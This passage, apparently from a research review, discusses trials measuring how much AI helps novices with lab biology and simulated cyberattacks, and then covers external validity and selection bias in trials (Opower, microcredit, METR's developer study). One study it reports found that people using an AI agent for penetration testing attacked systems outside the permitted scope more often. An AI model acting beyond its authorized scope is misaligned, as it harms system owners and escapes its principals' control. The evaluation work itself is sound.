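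The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final one in the DNA assembly task. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries forward. But the same pattern appeared in all four tasks, with a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. AI seems to have helped people begin the work and make progress, but it didn't clearly help them finish.

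The participants' views are consistent with modest help from AI. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more heavily didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, but heavier use wasn't randomly assigned, and those who were struggling may have asked AI for more help.

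### What experts expected

The result surprised almost everyone. When the researchers calculated how many participants they needed, they assumed that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before it was known. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The table shows their median forecasts.

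| Who | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists predicted the success rates least accurately, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they also expected the smallest relative gain from AI, and their predicted ratio of 1.3 is close to the pooled estimate for the core sequence. The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately but still expected AI to double them. Such errors matter beyond this trial because anyone who estimates risk without laboratory data has to rely on similar guesses. Growing cells was easier for novices than the planners had expected, and the later tasks were much harder.

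### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller laboratory experiment that came before the publication of Active Site's results. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Their task was to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days.

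Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about one time in four. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices could do without that help. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the control group, but its description of the attempts implies two.

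The pilot is more useful for its observations. An earlier version of the chatbot that could speak and process video kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Trials of hacking skill

Hacking is a useful comparison with biology because it is hard technical work done entirely on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for AISI that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and randomly assigned 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks with or without AI chatbots. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the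 harder attacks, even with AI, and most of the differences could be due to chance.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which resembles the early progress in Active Site's trial. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Refusals may have reduced the effect, since half of the people with AI encountered them, whereas Active Site had removed the models' filters.

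A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. This retest had no human participants or control group, so it did not measure uplift. But a novice would only need to know how to start an agent that can do the whole task.

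People can still add something to an agent's work. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which security workers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They formed 20 pairs of people with similar experience, randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent, and allowed everyone eight hours. People with the agent found more genuine weaknesses and reached more of the network, although the highest individual score came from someone without AI. The agent working alone did not break into any of the internal machines. People using it also attacked systems outside the permitted area much more often, which a count of weaknesses would not include.

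### Why did computer tasks and laboratory tasks give different pictures?

Low success rates don't explain the difference. Without AI, about 5% of answers in Zhang and colleagues' study were correct, close to the 6.6% of participants who completed Active Site's core sequence. Better models don't explain it either, because both studies used models from around mid-2025. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gap, because the intervals for the two effects overlap only slightly. From a 5% starting point, the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to a success rate about 2.4 times as high, while the high end of Active Site's pooled estimate is 2.62 times.

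The most convincing explanation is that someone has to carry out the AI's advice. In a written test, participants only have to copy the model's correct answer, but in a laboratory they still have to handle the materials, use the equipment and notice when something has gone wrong. The hacking trial supports this explanation, because people with chatbots also struggled there, and they had to carry out the steps themselves even though the work was digital. The agents that later solved the challenges could act on their own ideas, but they also ran on newer models, so the retest can't separate the effect of acting directly from the effect of better knowledge.

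A long procedure also has more steps where people can fail. Suppose 55% of a control group succeed at the first of three tasks, 30% of those succeed at the second, and 40% of those succeed at the third. Then 6.6% complete all three. If AI raises success at the first task to 69% and changes nothing else, 8.3% complete all three. The gain of 14 percentage points on one task raises overall success by less than two points, or about one extra person in a group of 77. If AI helped at every task, the gains would multiply, so the hardest task matters most.

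In Active Site's trial, assembling DNA was one of the hardest stages. Hong and colleagues found in the participants' transcripts that the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for it. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Hong and colleagues offer two further explanations. Experts write test questions in precise technical language, so participants can paste a well-posed problem into the chatbot. A novice in a laboratory may not know what has gone wrong, let alone how to describe it, and may not recognise a bad answer. Participants may also have used the models poorly. 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. If poor use was the main problem, the trial underestimates what practised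 users could do, but practice alone would have helped much less if the models lacked the necessary knowledge. We can't tell from the trial how much each explanation contributed.

### What about experienced people?

No published laboratory trial appears to compare experienced biologists with and without AI. The laboratory trials recruited novices, and the trials with PhD-level biologists stopped at a written plan. This gap is serious because experienced people already have the practical skills that the novices lacked, and they can spot some of the bad advice. If missing skills and undetected bad advice were the main obstacles in Active Site's trial, AI could help an experienced person more than the trial's results suggest.

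On the other hand, experienced people have less to learn. In the hacking trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, as novices did in customer support. But in the early OpenAI trial, experts gained more than students, and the chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5 got more help from the model the more expertise they had. The size of the gain probably depends on whether the user mainly lacks information or the ability to judge it, and written tasks can't show how this affects laboratory work.

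Unpublished research may fill part of the gap. According to Transformer, internal studies at the AI Security Institute have found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This finding doesn't show uplift without a comparison group, since a few people with AI succeeded in Active Site's trial too. The institute says it aims to release more of its results on laboratory work.

Trials with experts would be harder to run than Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. One of the people who ran that trial argues that a lack of skilled staff is a greater obstacle than a lack of money (METR, 2026). Teams of experts are also harder to recruit than students. Researchers can check whether a novice has completed an established procedure, but it is much less clear how they should score an expert's attempt at something new, and the expert's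 work may produce dangerous knowledge.

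## Why can a sound trial mislead about another setting?

No published laboratory trial covers experienced biologists, so estimates of how much AI helps them have to rely on results from elsewhere, usually from novices. Development economists often do the same. They test a programme in one country, such as cash payments to families whose children attend school, and then advise another country on whether to adopt it. A trial can measure the effect correctly in the first country and still lead to bad advice in the second, because the effect may be different there.

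### The case for trials

Randomized trials spread quickly in development economics after 2003, when Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan founded the research centre J-PAL at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By December 2018, J-PAL listed 927 trials in 81 countries, according to *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (Ravallion, 2018). Ravallion, a critic, quotes Duflo calling trials the "tool of choice" and the econometrician Guido Imbens placing them "at the very top" of the hierarchy of evidence.

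In *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, Pritchett (2021), another critic, separates two sources of uncertainty about an estimate. One is chance, which matters less as the sample grows. The other is the risk that the groups being compared already differed, which a bigger sample does not reduce. Random assignment removes this second problem on average, even if the researchers have no theory of what affects the outcome.

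Trials have also cast doubt on popular beliefs, such as the belief that microcredit (small loans to poor households) is a way out of poverty. In 2015, one journal issue published six trials that seemed to undermine this claim. Morduch (2020) describes their publication as a triumph for trials as a method and a blow to microcredit.

Some supporters of trials recognize that results may not hold elsewhere. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), which Imbens wrote with Susan Athey, accepts that neither trials nor observational studies can guarantee external validity. But it also cites the argument that a study without internal validity has little value. If a study is wrong about its own participants, it is hard to trust it about other people.

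### Supporting conditions

The economist Angus Deaton accepts that a trial can be right about its participants, but objects to how people use the result. "Nothing works except in context," he writes in *Randomization in the tropics revisited* (2019). In his view, a study's external validity depends on its use, so the same study can be valid for one use and not for another.

A treatment produces its effect only in combination with other conditions, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's work helps explain why a result may not hold where those conditions are absent. Deaton retells an example by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, in which opening a window sets off an absurd chain of events that ends with a woodpecker sharpening a pencil. A randomized trial in that house would correctly find that opening the window sharpens pencils, but opening a window in almost any other house would have no such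 effect, because there would be no woodpecker.

Supporting conditions in real trials are harder to spot. Ravallion describes a trial that gave people on a public work scheme a voucher for a wage subsidy, payable to any firm that hired them. The vouchers raised employment, but records later showed that very few firms had claimed the subsidy. Interviews suggested that workers had used the voucher as a letter of introduction. This worked partly because few people had one and local people did not know that a lottery had decided who got it. A government that copied the subsidy but sent the money straight to firms would have left out the voucher that helped workers get hired.

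A trial that finds no effect can mislead for the same reason. The treatment may have failed because a condition it needs was missing, and it could succeed in a setting that has it.

One reply to Deaton and Cartwright is to repeat the trial in different places. Banerjee and colleagues tested a programme that gave very poor households cash, assets and training in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru, and found lasting economic gains. Deaton calls the agreement across countries surprising, but doubts that ordinary government workers would get the same results as a trial's motivated staff. In Kenya, for instance, the gains from hiring contract teachers vanished when the government ran the scheme.

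Deaton also borrows Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that the farmer feeds every morning until Christmas, when he wrings its neck. The chicken had hundreds of replications, but none at Christmas. Repeating a trial is useful if the new sites differ in the conditions that might matter, and much less useful if researchers keep choosing similar sites, a problem that Allcott found in energy-saving programmes. To know which conditions might matter, researchers need some idea of how the treatment works. Pritchett uses fertiliser as an example. Agronomists understand how plants grow, so they can recommend an amount for a particular soil, moisture level and stage of growth. They could not do this from a list of places where fertiliser "worked".

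### A weaker study from the right place

If a trial from elsewhere might mislead, a local study without randomization could be a better guide. One way to compare them is by mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. It equals the squared bias plus the variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the study were repeated.

Ravallion shows that a trial can be less accurate than an observational study even in the trial's own setting. Suppose a trial has no bias and a variance of 2. An observational study, in which people choose whether to take part in the programme, has a bias of 0.5. But it is cheaper, so the same budget buys twice the sample and cuts the variance to 1. The trial's mean squared error is 2, and the observational study's is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25. The observational study's estimate falls within one unit of the truth 62% of the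 time, compared with 52% for the trial's.

These numbers are invented, and Ravallion concedes that researchers know little about how large the biases in observational studies usually are. Researchers can't estimate an observational study's bias from its own data, as they can a trial's variance.

A trial from another place has an additional source of error. Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, compare the two options like this:

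Error of the local observational study = its sampling variance + (its bias)²

Error of the trial from elsewhere = its sampling variance + the variance of the true effect between places

Research on class size shows how estimates can differ between settings. In a trial in Tennessee, adding ten pupils to a class lowered test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. An experiment in India implied that ten more pupils raised scores by 0.064 standard deviations, although that could be chance. Comparing larger and smaller Indian classes without an experiment gives a rise of 0.027.

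Suppose the true value for India is 0.064. The simple Indian comparison would then be off by 0.037, a squared error of 0.0014. The Tennessee trial would be off by 0.334, a squared error of 0.112, which is about 80 times as large. A trial from Kenya, where ten fewer pupils raised scores by 0.042 to 0.064, would have been a better choice than the Tennessee trial, but its squared error of 0.011 to 0.016 is still at least eight times that of the Indian comparison. These calculations ignore sampling variance, and Pritchett and Sandefur call them illustrative because so few studies report both kinds of estimate.

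Pritchett and Sandefur later reached the same conclusion about microcredit, migration and education. In *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (2015), they found that local observational evidence did better than experiments from elsewhere. Pritchett (2021) estimates that, under plausible assumptions, relying only on rigorous studies from elsewhere triples the typical error in predicting the effect of private schooling.

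Pritchett and Sandefur also argue that applying a trial's result to other countries requires an assumption about how biased the observational studies there are. Suppose observational studies put a programme's effect at 0 in one country and 10 in another, and a trial in a third country finds 5. Anyone who applies the trial's result to both countries must believe that the programme works equally well in each, and that the first study is 5 too low and the second 5 too high. This could be true, but the trial provides no evidence for it.

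However, bias sometimes runs in opposite directions, which counts against relying on local data. In a study by Cox and Jimenez that Pritchett and Sandefur review, private-school pupils scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than public-school pupils in Colombia, but 0.14 lower in Tanzania, where public secondary schools selected pupils by examination. After adjusting for selection, Cox and Jimenez estimated that private schools raised scores in both countries, by 0.42 in Colombia and 0.75 in Tanzania. If the adjusted figures are right, the simple comparison in Tanzania was off by 0.89 and had the wrong sign. A local study needs to account for the main reasons people choose the treatment before it can compete with a trial.

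The Copilot experiments by Cui and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the same kind for AI, because they estimated the rise in output both with the lottery (27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture, 54% at the manufacturer) and without it (8% at Microsoft, 53% at Accenture). If the lottery-based estimates are correct, the errors in percentage points are:

| Evidence used | Error for Microsoft | Error for Accenture |
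|---|---|---|
| Same company, no lottery | 19 | 35 |
| Lottery at the other of these two companies | 9 | 9 |
| Lottery at the manufacturer | 27 | 36 |

In this table, the trial from another setting does better than the local comparison in two of the four cases, and almost as well in a third. The lottery-based estimates are very uncertain, so we can't tell from the table which kind of evidence is generally better for AI. But the table doesn't support a rule that local evidence is always better. Pritchett doesn't propose such a rule, and argues that decision-makers should weigh trials from elsewhere together with everything else they know.

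### How much do effects vary between places?

The outcome of this comparison depends heavily on how much the true effect varies between settings. If it varies little, it is hard to find better evidence than a good trial from elsewhere.

Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, collected 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, 474 of them randomized. For the median combination of programme and outcome, a prediction about a similar study would get the direction of the effect right 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The typical error in predicting the size of the effect, on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, was 2.15 times the average effect. For a programme that raises school attendance by 10 points on average, that would be an error of more than 20 points. Predictions seem to have been slightly less accurate in the final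 paper, Vivalt (2020), from which Collins's *Generalisability* cites figures of 61% and about 2.5 times.

Some programmes were much more predictable than others. Predictions of the direction of the effect were right at least 90% of the time for bed nets on malaria, conditional cash payments on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For most outcomes of microcredit and financial training, predictions were barely better than chance.

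Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from seven microcredit trials. The trials took place in seven countries, from Bosnia to the Philippines, and the lenders' interest rates ranged from 12% to 100% a year. Even if the true effects had been identical, the trials would have produced different estimates by chance. Meager separated this chance variation from real differences with a model that has two levels:

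estimate in site k ~ N(true effect in site k, s²)

true effect in site k ~ N(average effect, σ²)

N is a bell curve with the given centre and variance. The first line describes how far an estimate might fall from the true effect at its own site, where s is the estimate's standard error. The second describes how widely the true effects spread around their average.

Suppose the average effect across many sites is 10, and a trial in one site finds 30 with a standard error of 10. If σ is also 10, the model gives equal weight to the trial and the average, and estimates the effect in that site at 20. If σ is only 5, a true effect of 30 would be very unusual, and the estimate falls to 14. For a new site without a trial, the best guess is 10 in either case, but the plausible range runs from about −10 to 30 if σ is 10, and from 0 to 20 if it is 5.

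Meager found that about 60% of the variation between the microcredit estimates was due to chance, and concluded that the trials had reasonable external validity. An earlier version, *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015), explains why this conclusion differs from Pritchett and Sandefur's. Their method assumes that the effects in different sites are unrelated, and it exaggerates the differences between them if they are related.

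Vivalt attributes only 9% of the variation in results to chance, but that figure covers 20 kinds of programme, and programmes with the same label can be quite different. The way each researcher measures variation also matters. Meager's average effects were only around 5% of the control group's average and could be zero. When effects are that small, predicting their direction is little better than guessing, and any error looks large relative to the average. Yet a government that wanted to know whether microcredit would transform poor households' incomes could have learned from the first few trials that it probably wouldn't. Whether a result applies in another setting therefore depends partly on how precise an answer the decision requires.

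### Adjusting for who takes part

Meager also found that the effect on profits was close to zero for households that had never run a business. For those that had, it was large on average but much less certain. A country with more existing business owners might therefore see a larger average effect, and researchers can adjust for such differences if they know the effect on each group:

Effect in the target setting = Σ (group's share of the target setting × effect on that group)

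The symbol Σ means that we add the products for all groups. For example, suppose an AI tool raises novices' output by 30% and experts' output by 0%. In a trial where 80% of participants are novices, the average effect is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 0% = 24%. In a workforce where 30% are novices, it is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 0% = 9%. A manager who applied the trial's average to this workforce would expect more than two and a half times the real gain, even though the trial's result was correct.

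Egami and Hartman, in *Elements of External Validity*, describe several ways to make this adjustment. Researchers can give more weight to participants who resemble the people in the target setting, model how the effect varies with people's characteristics, or combine the two in case one is wrong. Deaton recommends planning for the adjustment by dividing participants into the relevant groups before randomizing.

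The formula is correct only if the effect on each group is the same in the trial and the target setting. Suppose novices gain 40% on well-documented code and 10% on other code. In the trial, two-thirds of the novices had good documentation, so their average gain was 30%. In the workforce, only one in six novices has it, so their average gain is 15%, and the average for the whole workforce is 4.5% instead of 9%. If nobody recorded how well the code was documented, the trial's data would not reveal the error.

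Recording more about participants only partly solves this problem. Pritchett and Sandefur point out that important differences between settings often belong to a whole economy or institution, so everyone in a local trial shares the same conditions. If a company requires two people to review every code change, a trial there can't show how AI would affect output under a looser rule. Researchers need trials in several places to learn about such conditions. *From Local to Global* (2019) used data from many countries and years to study how the sexes of a family's children affect later births and parents' work. The effects varied considerably, but characteristics of the individuals and countries explained some of the variation.

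### What does a laboratory result depend on?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether Active Site's result for novices would also hold for trained biologists.

The novices' difficulties suggest that AI's help depends on correct advice and on a user who can describe problems clearly, notice bad advice and carry out good advice by hand. A trained biologist would probably do all three better, so AI might help a biologist where it failed to help the novices.

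On the other hand, Active Site supplied unfiltered models, training in how to use them and a fully equipped laboratory. The trial therefore can't show whether AI would help someone who lacked these.

Reweighting the results from novices can't tell us the effect for trained biologists, because the formula needs an estimated effect for each group and the trial had no experienced participants. Including a few would not have helped much. Suppose AI raises completion by 40 percentage points among people with good practical skills and does nothing for anyone else. If 5% of participants have those skills, the average effect is 2 points, or one or two extra completions in a group of 77, which is too few to distinguish from chance. In a group where 80% have the skills, the same AI system would raise completion by 32 points.

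## How does the choice of sites and participants bias the estimate?

Active Site deliberately recruited novices, so its result clearly excludes experienced biologists. In many trials the gap is harder to see. The companies that agree to host a trial and the people who agree to take part may gain more or less from the treatment than others would. Economists call this site selection bias when it comes from which companies, hospitals or towns take part.

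### The Opower energy reports

Some of the best evidence on this bias comes from trials of an American energy-saving programme. Opower, a company that works for electric utilities, mails households a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with that of their 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size and gives tips for using less. Utilities can easily leave a random group of households off the mailing list, so nearly every utility that bought the programme also ran a randomized trial of it. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, collected 111 of these trials, covering 58 utilities and 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States.

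Researchers have rarely tested one treatment so many times with so little variation. This allowed Allcott to use the first ten trials to predict the results of the next 101, and then check the predictions.

Conditions were good for predicting the effect in later households. The first ten trials included 508,000 households in different parts of the country, and Allcott had data on their electricity use, income, housing and heating. The letters cut their electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott then adjusted for differences between these households and the later ones in two ways. Giving more weight to households that resembled the later ones led to a predicted cut of about 1.7%. Assuming that the effect changes linearly with each characteristic led to a predicted cut of about 1.9%.

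The true average in the next 101 sites was 1.26%. The predictions were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or about a third and a half of that average. In a national programme, errors of that size would amount to $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year.

The straight-line adjustment did worse than no adjustment. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes and were three times as common at the later sites, so the adjustment raised the predicted effect by about 0.24 points. But the actual effect at the later sites was lower, for reasons that were not apparent from the household data. Predicted and actual effects were not correlated across the later sites.

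### Why did the early sites do better?

Opower's founders began with personal contacts, then cold-called other utilities. They talked to between 50 and 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Allcott says economists look for experimental partners in a very similar way. Neither Opower nor the utilities knew where the letters would work best, so they could hardly have picked the most responsive regions on purpose.

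Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to sign up early, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they were less engaged with the company.

Many utilities also deliberately started with the households that used the most electricity, because these had the most to cut, and added others later. On average, each new group saved 0.09 percentage points less than the group before it. Starting with heavy users is a sensible way to introduce an uncertain programme, but it makes the early results a poor guide to the effect on all households.

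The characteristics of utilities that Allcott could measure explain just under a third of the decline from early to later sites. Because the rest is unexplained, even 111 trials may not give an unbiased prediction for the whole country. Applying the trials' simple average nationally gives estimated savings of $1.80 billion in the first year. Adjusting for the measured characteristics reduces the estimate to $1.45 billion, but the true figure could still be different.

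The same problem can have serious consequences in medicine. Allcott recounts two large trials in the 1990s that tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. The trials accepted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. They found that the operation was relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some patients there might have done better with drugs.

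For Opower's letters, a randomized trial at another utility was a better guide than a non-randomized comparison of households' electricity use before and after the letters at the same utility, so Allcott doesn't conclude that researchers should give up randomization. Pritchett and Sandefur found the reverse for class sizes, where a non-randomized study in the same place was a better guide than a randomized trial elsewhere.

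### Sites that expect to gain

Opower's letters were unlikely to do a utility much harm, but some treatments could make things worse, such as a new loan contract that might lead more borrowers to default. Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, calls trials of such treatments "risky" and argues that managers will agree to one mostly when they expect a benefit. If their forecasts are even partly accurate, the sites in the trial will gain more than the average site. Repeating the trial elsewhere won't remove the bias, because the managers of every new site will also have agreed to take part.

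This bias can make a trial less accurate than a simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters. Suppose a new accounting system would give every firm an efficiency score of 100. Three firms in ten now score 80 and the other seven score 110, so adopting the system everywhere would lower the average by 1, from 101 to 100. Only the firms that score 80 agree to a trial, which measures a gain of 20. If those firms had instead adopted the system on their own, a researcher comparing adopters, at 100, with non-adopters, at 110, would have found a loss of 10. The trial is off by 21 and the simple comparison by 9.

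In this version of Ahlin's model, the trial has the larger error whenever fewer than half of the sites would agree to it. If firms instead start out equal and differ in how well the new system suits them, the two errors are the same size. These results are theoretical, and Ahlin has no data on how often they occur in practice.

This kind of selection can be weaker when almost everyone would accept the treatment, as with free cash, or when the trial needs no one else's permission, as when an online shop varies its own prices. Managers who doubt the treatment may also agree to a trial if it costs them little, involves few of their clients and is likely to teach them something. Selection becomes stronger if hosting the trial is expensive or managers don't trust the researchers. Refusals can be very common. Allcott mentions an evaluation of American job training for which researchers approached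 200 sites and only 16 agreed.

### A formula for the bias

The same formula describes the bias whether the participants are utilities, people or tasks:

Mean effect among participants − mean effect overall = Cov(participation, effect) ÷ participation rate

Cov stands for covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. Here it is positive if those who gain more are more likely to take part, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if gain and likelihood of taking part are uncorrelated.

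The formula follows from the definition of covariance. Let P equal 1 for those who take part and 0 for the others, and let τ be the effect on each of them. The mean effect among participants is the mean of P × τ divided by the participation rate, which is the mean of P. The covariance of P and τ is the mean of P × τ minus the participation rate times the mean of τ. Dividing this covariance by the participation rate gives the mean effect among participants minus the mean effect across both groups combined.

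Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 60% of a developer's tasks and 60% of the time on the other 40%. The average saving per task is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30%. Now suppose the developer withholds half of the high-gain tasks from a trial. Those tasks make up 20% of the total, so the participation rate is 0.8. The calculation is then:

- Mean of P × τ: 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 18
- Covariance: 18 − 0.8 × 30 = −6
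- Bias: −6 ÷ 0.8 = −7.5

The trial's estimate will be 22.5% instead of 30%. A larger trial would only give the wrong answer more precisely.

The bias also equals the missing share multiplied by the difference between the mean effects on participants and non-participants, which here is 0.2 × (22.5 − 60), or again −7.5. To correct the estimate, a researcher would need to know the missing share and what the mean effect on non-participants would have been, but can't get the second number from the trial itself.

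Olsen, Orr, Bell and Stuart, as described in a World Bank blog post, model the bias as the product of three factors: how much the effect varies, how much the chance of taking part varies relative to its average, and how strongly the two are correlated. If any factor is zero, there is no bias. A low participation rate is a warning sign, but it does not bias the estimate if the reasons for refusing are unrelated to the effect.

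### METR's follow-up of late 2025

METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to update its finding that developers took 19% longer with AI. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The developers supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. As before, they described each task before METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it.

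The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows a clear speed-up.

METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because a growing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, and some stayed out of the study for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more developers, although METR thinks that higher expectations of AI mattered more. One developer from the first trial was torn between helping with the research and continuing to use AI.

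Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

The figure of 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not of tasks, so a developer who withheld one task in 50 counts the same as one who withheld half. METR believes only a minority of tasks are missing, but it doesn't know how many. Suppose a quarter are missing and the saving on the rest is 4%, as it was for the new developers. For the true average to be 20%, the missing tasks would need an average saving of 68%. That is possible if many of them resemble the 20-hour task, but developers have badly overestimated AI's effect before.

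Some developers in the experiment were also less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were unusually slow ones, the remaining data make work without AI look faster than it is. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken, which could distort the result in either direction. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers, but are only weak evidence of the size of the speed-up.

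### Do developers withhold the right tasks?

METR's argument for a lower bound depends on whether developers can tell where AI will help. Developers withhold tasks based on how much they expect AI to help, but this biases the estimate only if their expectations are correlated with the actual gain.

An outside analyst looked for evidence of this in METR's published data and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the random draw, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, which supports METR's view of the direction of the bias. Among individual developers, the largest estimated effect was a saving of about 25%.

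The gap between 12% and 5% is too small to create much bias by itself. Suppose 30% of all tasks were of the first kind and developers withheld half of those. The true average saving would be 7.1%, and the trial's estimate would be 6.2%. For the bias to be large, the withheld tasks must be quite different from the submitted ones.

The analyst also tried a rough correction, which assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, that the missing tasks had larger effects by the same gap, and that the missing developers resembled the one who gained most. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%. The analyst deliberately chose values that favoured a large speed-up, including the one-hour cut-off, and didn't calculate margins of error. The 20% figure therefore illustrates how much selection could change the estimate, but it doesn't measure what happened on tasks that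 nobody submitted.

### Why do the two biases point in opposite directions?

Opower offered utilities a program they did not already have, and the utilities whose customers would respond most tended to join first. METR's developers already had AI, and taking part meant giving it up on about half of their tasks, so the developers who expected the most from AI had the most reason to refuse. The covariance between participation and the size of the effect was therefore positive for Opower and probably negative for METR.

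The bias in trials of an AI tool could change direction as the tool spreads. While access is scarce, a trial attracts people who expect to benefit from the tool. Once everyone has access, the same people avoid any trial that might take it away. If researchers compare an early trial with a later one, they could underestimate how much the tool has improved, because the first result is too high and the second too low.

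Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give anything up, but they have a different selection problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its 2026 survey of technical workers responded, although the response rate was much higher among METR's own staff and their contacts. Respondents who used AI more also reported larger gains. If heavy users were more willing to answer a survey about AI, the average reported gain is too high for technical workers in general. But the heaviest users might also have been too busy to reply, and METR has no data on people who didn't.

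### Companies that AI vendors choose

A company that sells AI tools needs customers to host its trials, as Opower did. Ahlin's argument suggests that firms will agree only if they expect a gain, because a poor tool could waste their time and money. The company also has a commercial reason to approach firms where its tool is likely to do well. Both kinds of selection would make the estimated gain too high for the average firm.

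Vendors sometimes run the trial on their own staff. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, hosted one of the GitHub Copilot experiments. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Microsoft's study of its own introduction of two coding agents. Microsoft's developers may get better technical support for these tools than developers elsewhere, which would make the gain larger than a typical customer could expect.

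Selection could also lower the estimate. Allcott points out that organizations willing to try new programmes may already have other good ones, so a further programme adds less. For instance, a firm keen to test a coding agent may already use a good autocomplete tool. Field experiments also don't always favour the product. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* reviews earlier experiments and reports that some found a significant increase in the number of completed pull requests, while others found no significant change. An upward bias seems more likely than a downward one when a vendor picks the firms, but nobody can be sure without results from firms that refused.

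The direction of the bias is much clearer for differences that researchers can measure. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which productivity rose by 21% to 40% for junior developers and 7% to 16% for senior ones. A trial at a firm with mostly junior staff will overstate the gain for a firm with mostly senior staff, but a manager who knows the mix at both firms can reweight the result. Correcting for a manager's private reasons for expecting a gain is much harder, and Opower's results show that adjusting only for measurable differences can make a prediction worse.

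### Students in place of attackers

Trials also use substitutes when the right people are too expensive or impossible to recruit. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of AI in legal work had used law students because practising lawyers cost too much. With a larger budget, the researcher could recruit some lawyers and compare the two groups. Biology trials can't recruit real attackers, so the attackers' participation rate is zero, and the formula for the bias is undefined because it divides by that rate. Applying a biology trial's result to attackers therefore requires an assumption that the trial can't test.

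Differences between students and attackers bias the estimate only if they change how much AI helps. A trait that raises success rates equally with and without AI leaves the gain in percentage points unchanged. Active Site, for example, advertised at universities and community events around Boston, among other places, and accepted only people who were free for all eight weeks. These volunteers may well have learned faster than most novices. In the internet-only group, people who scored higher on nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells.

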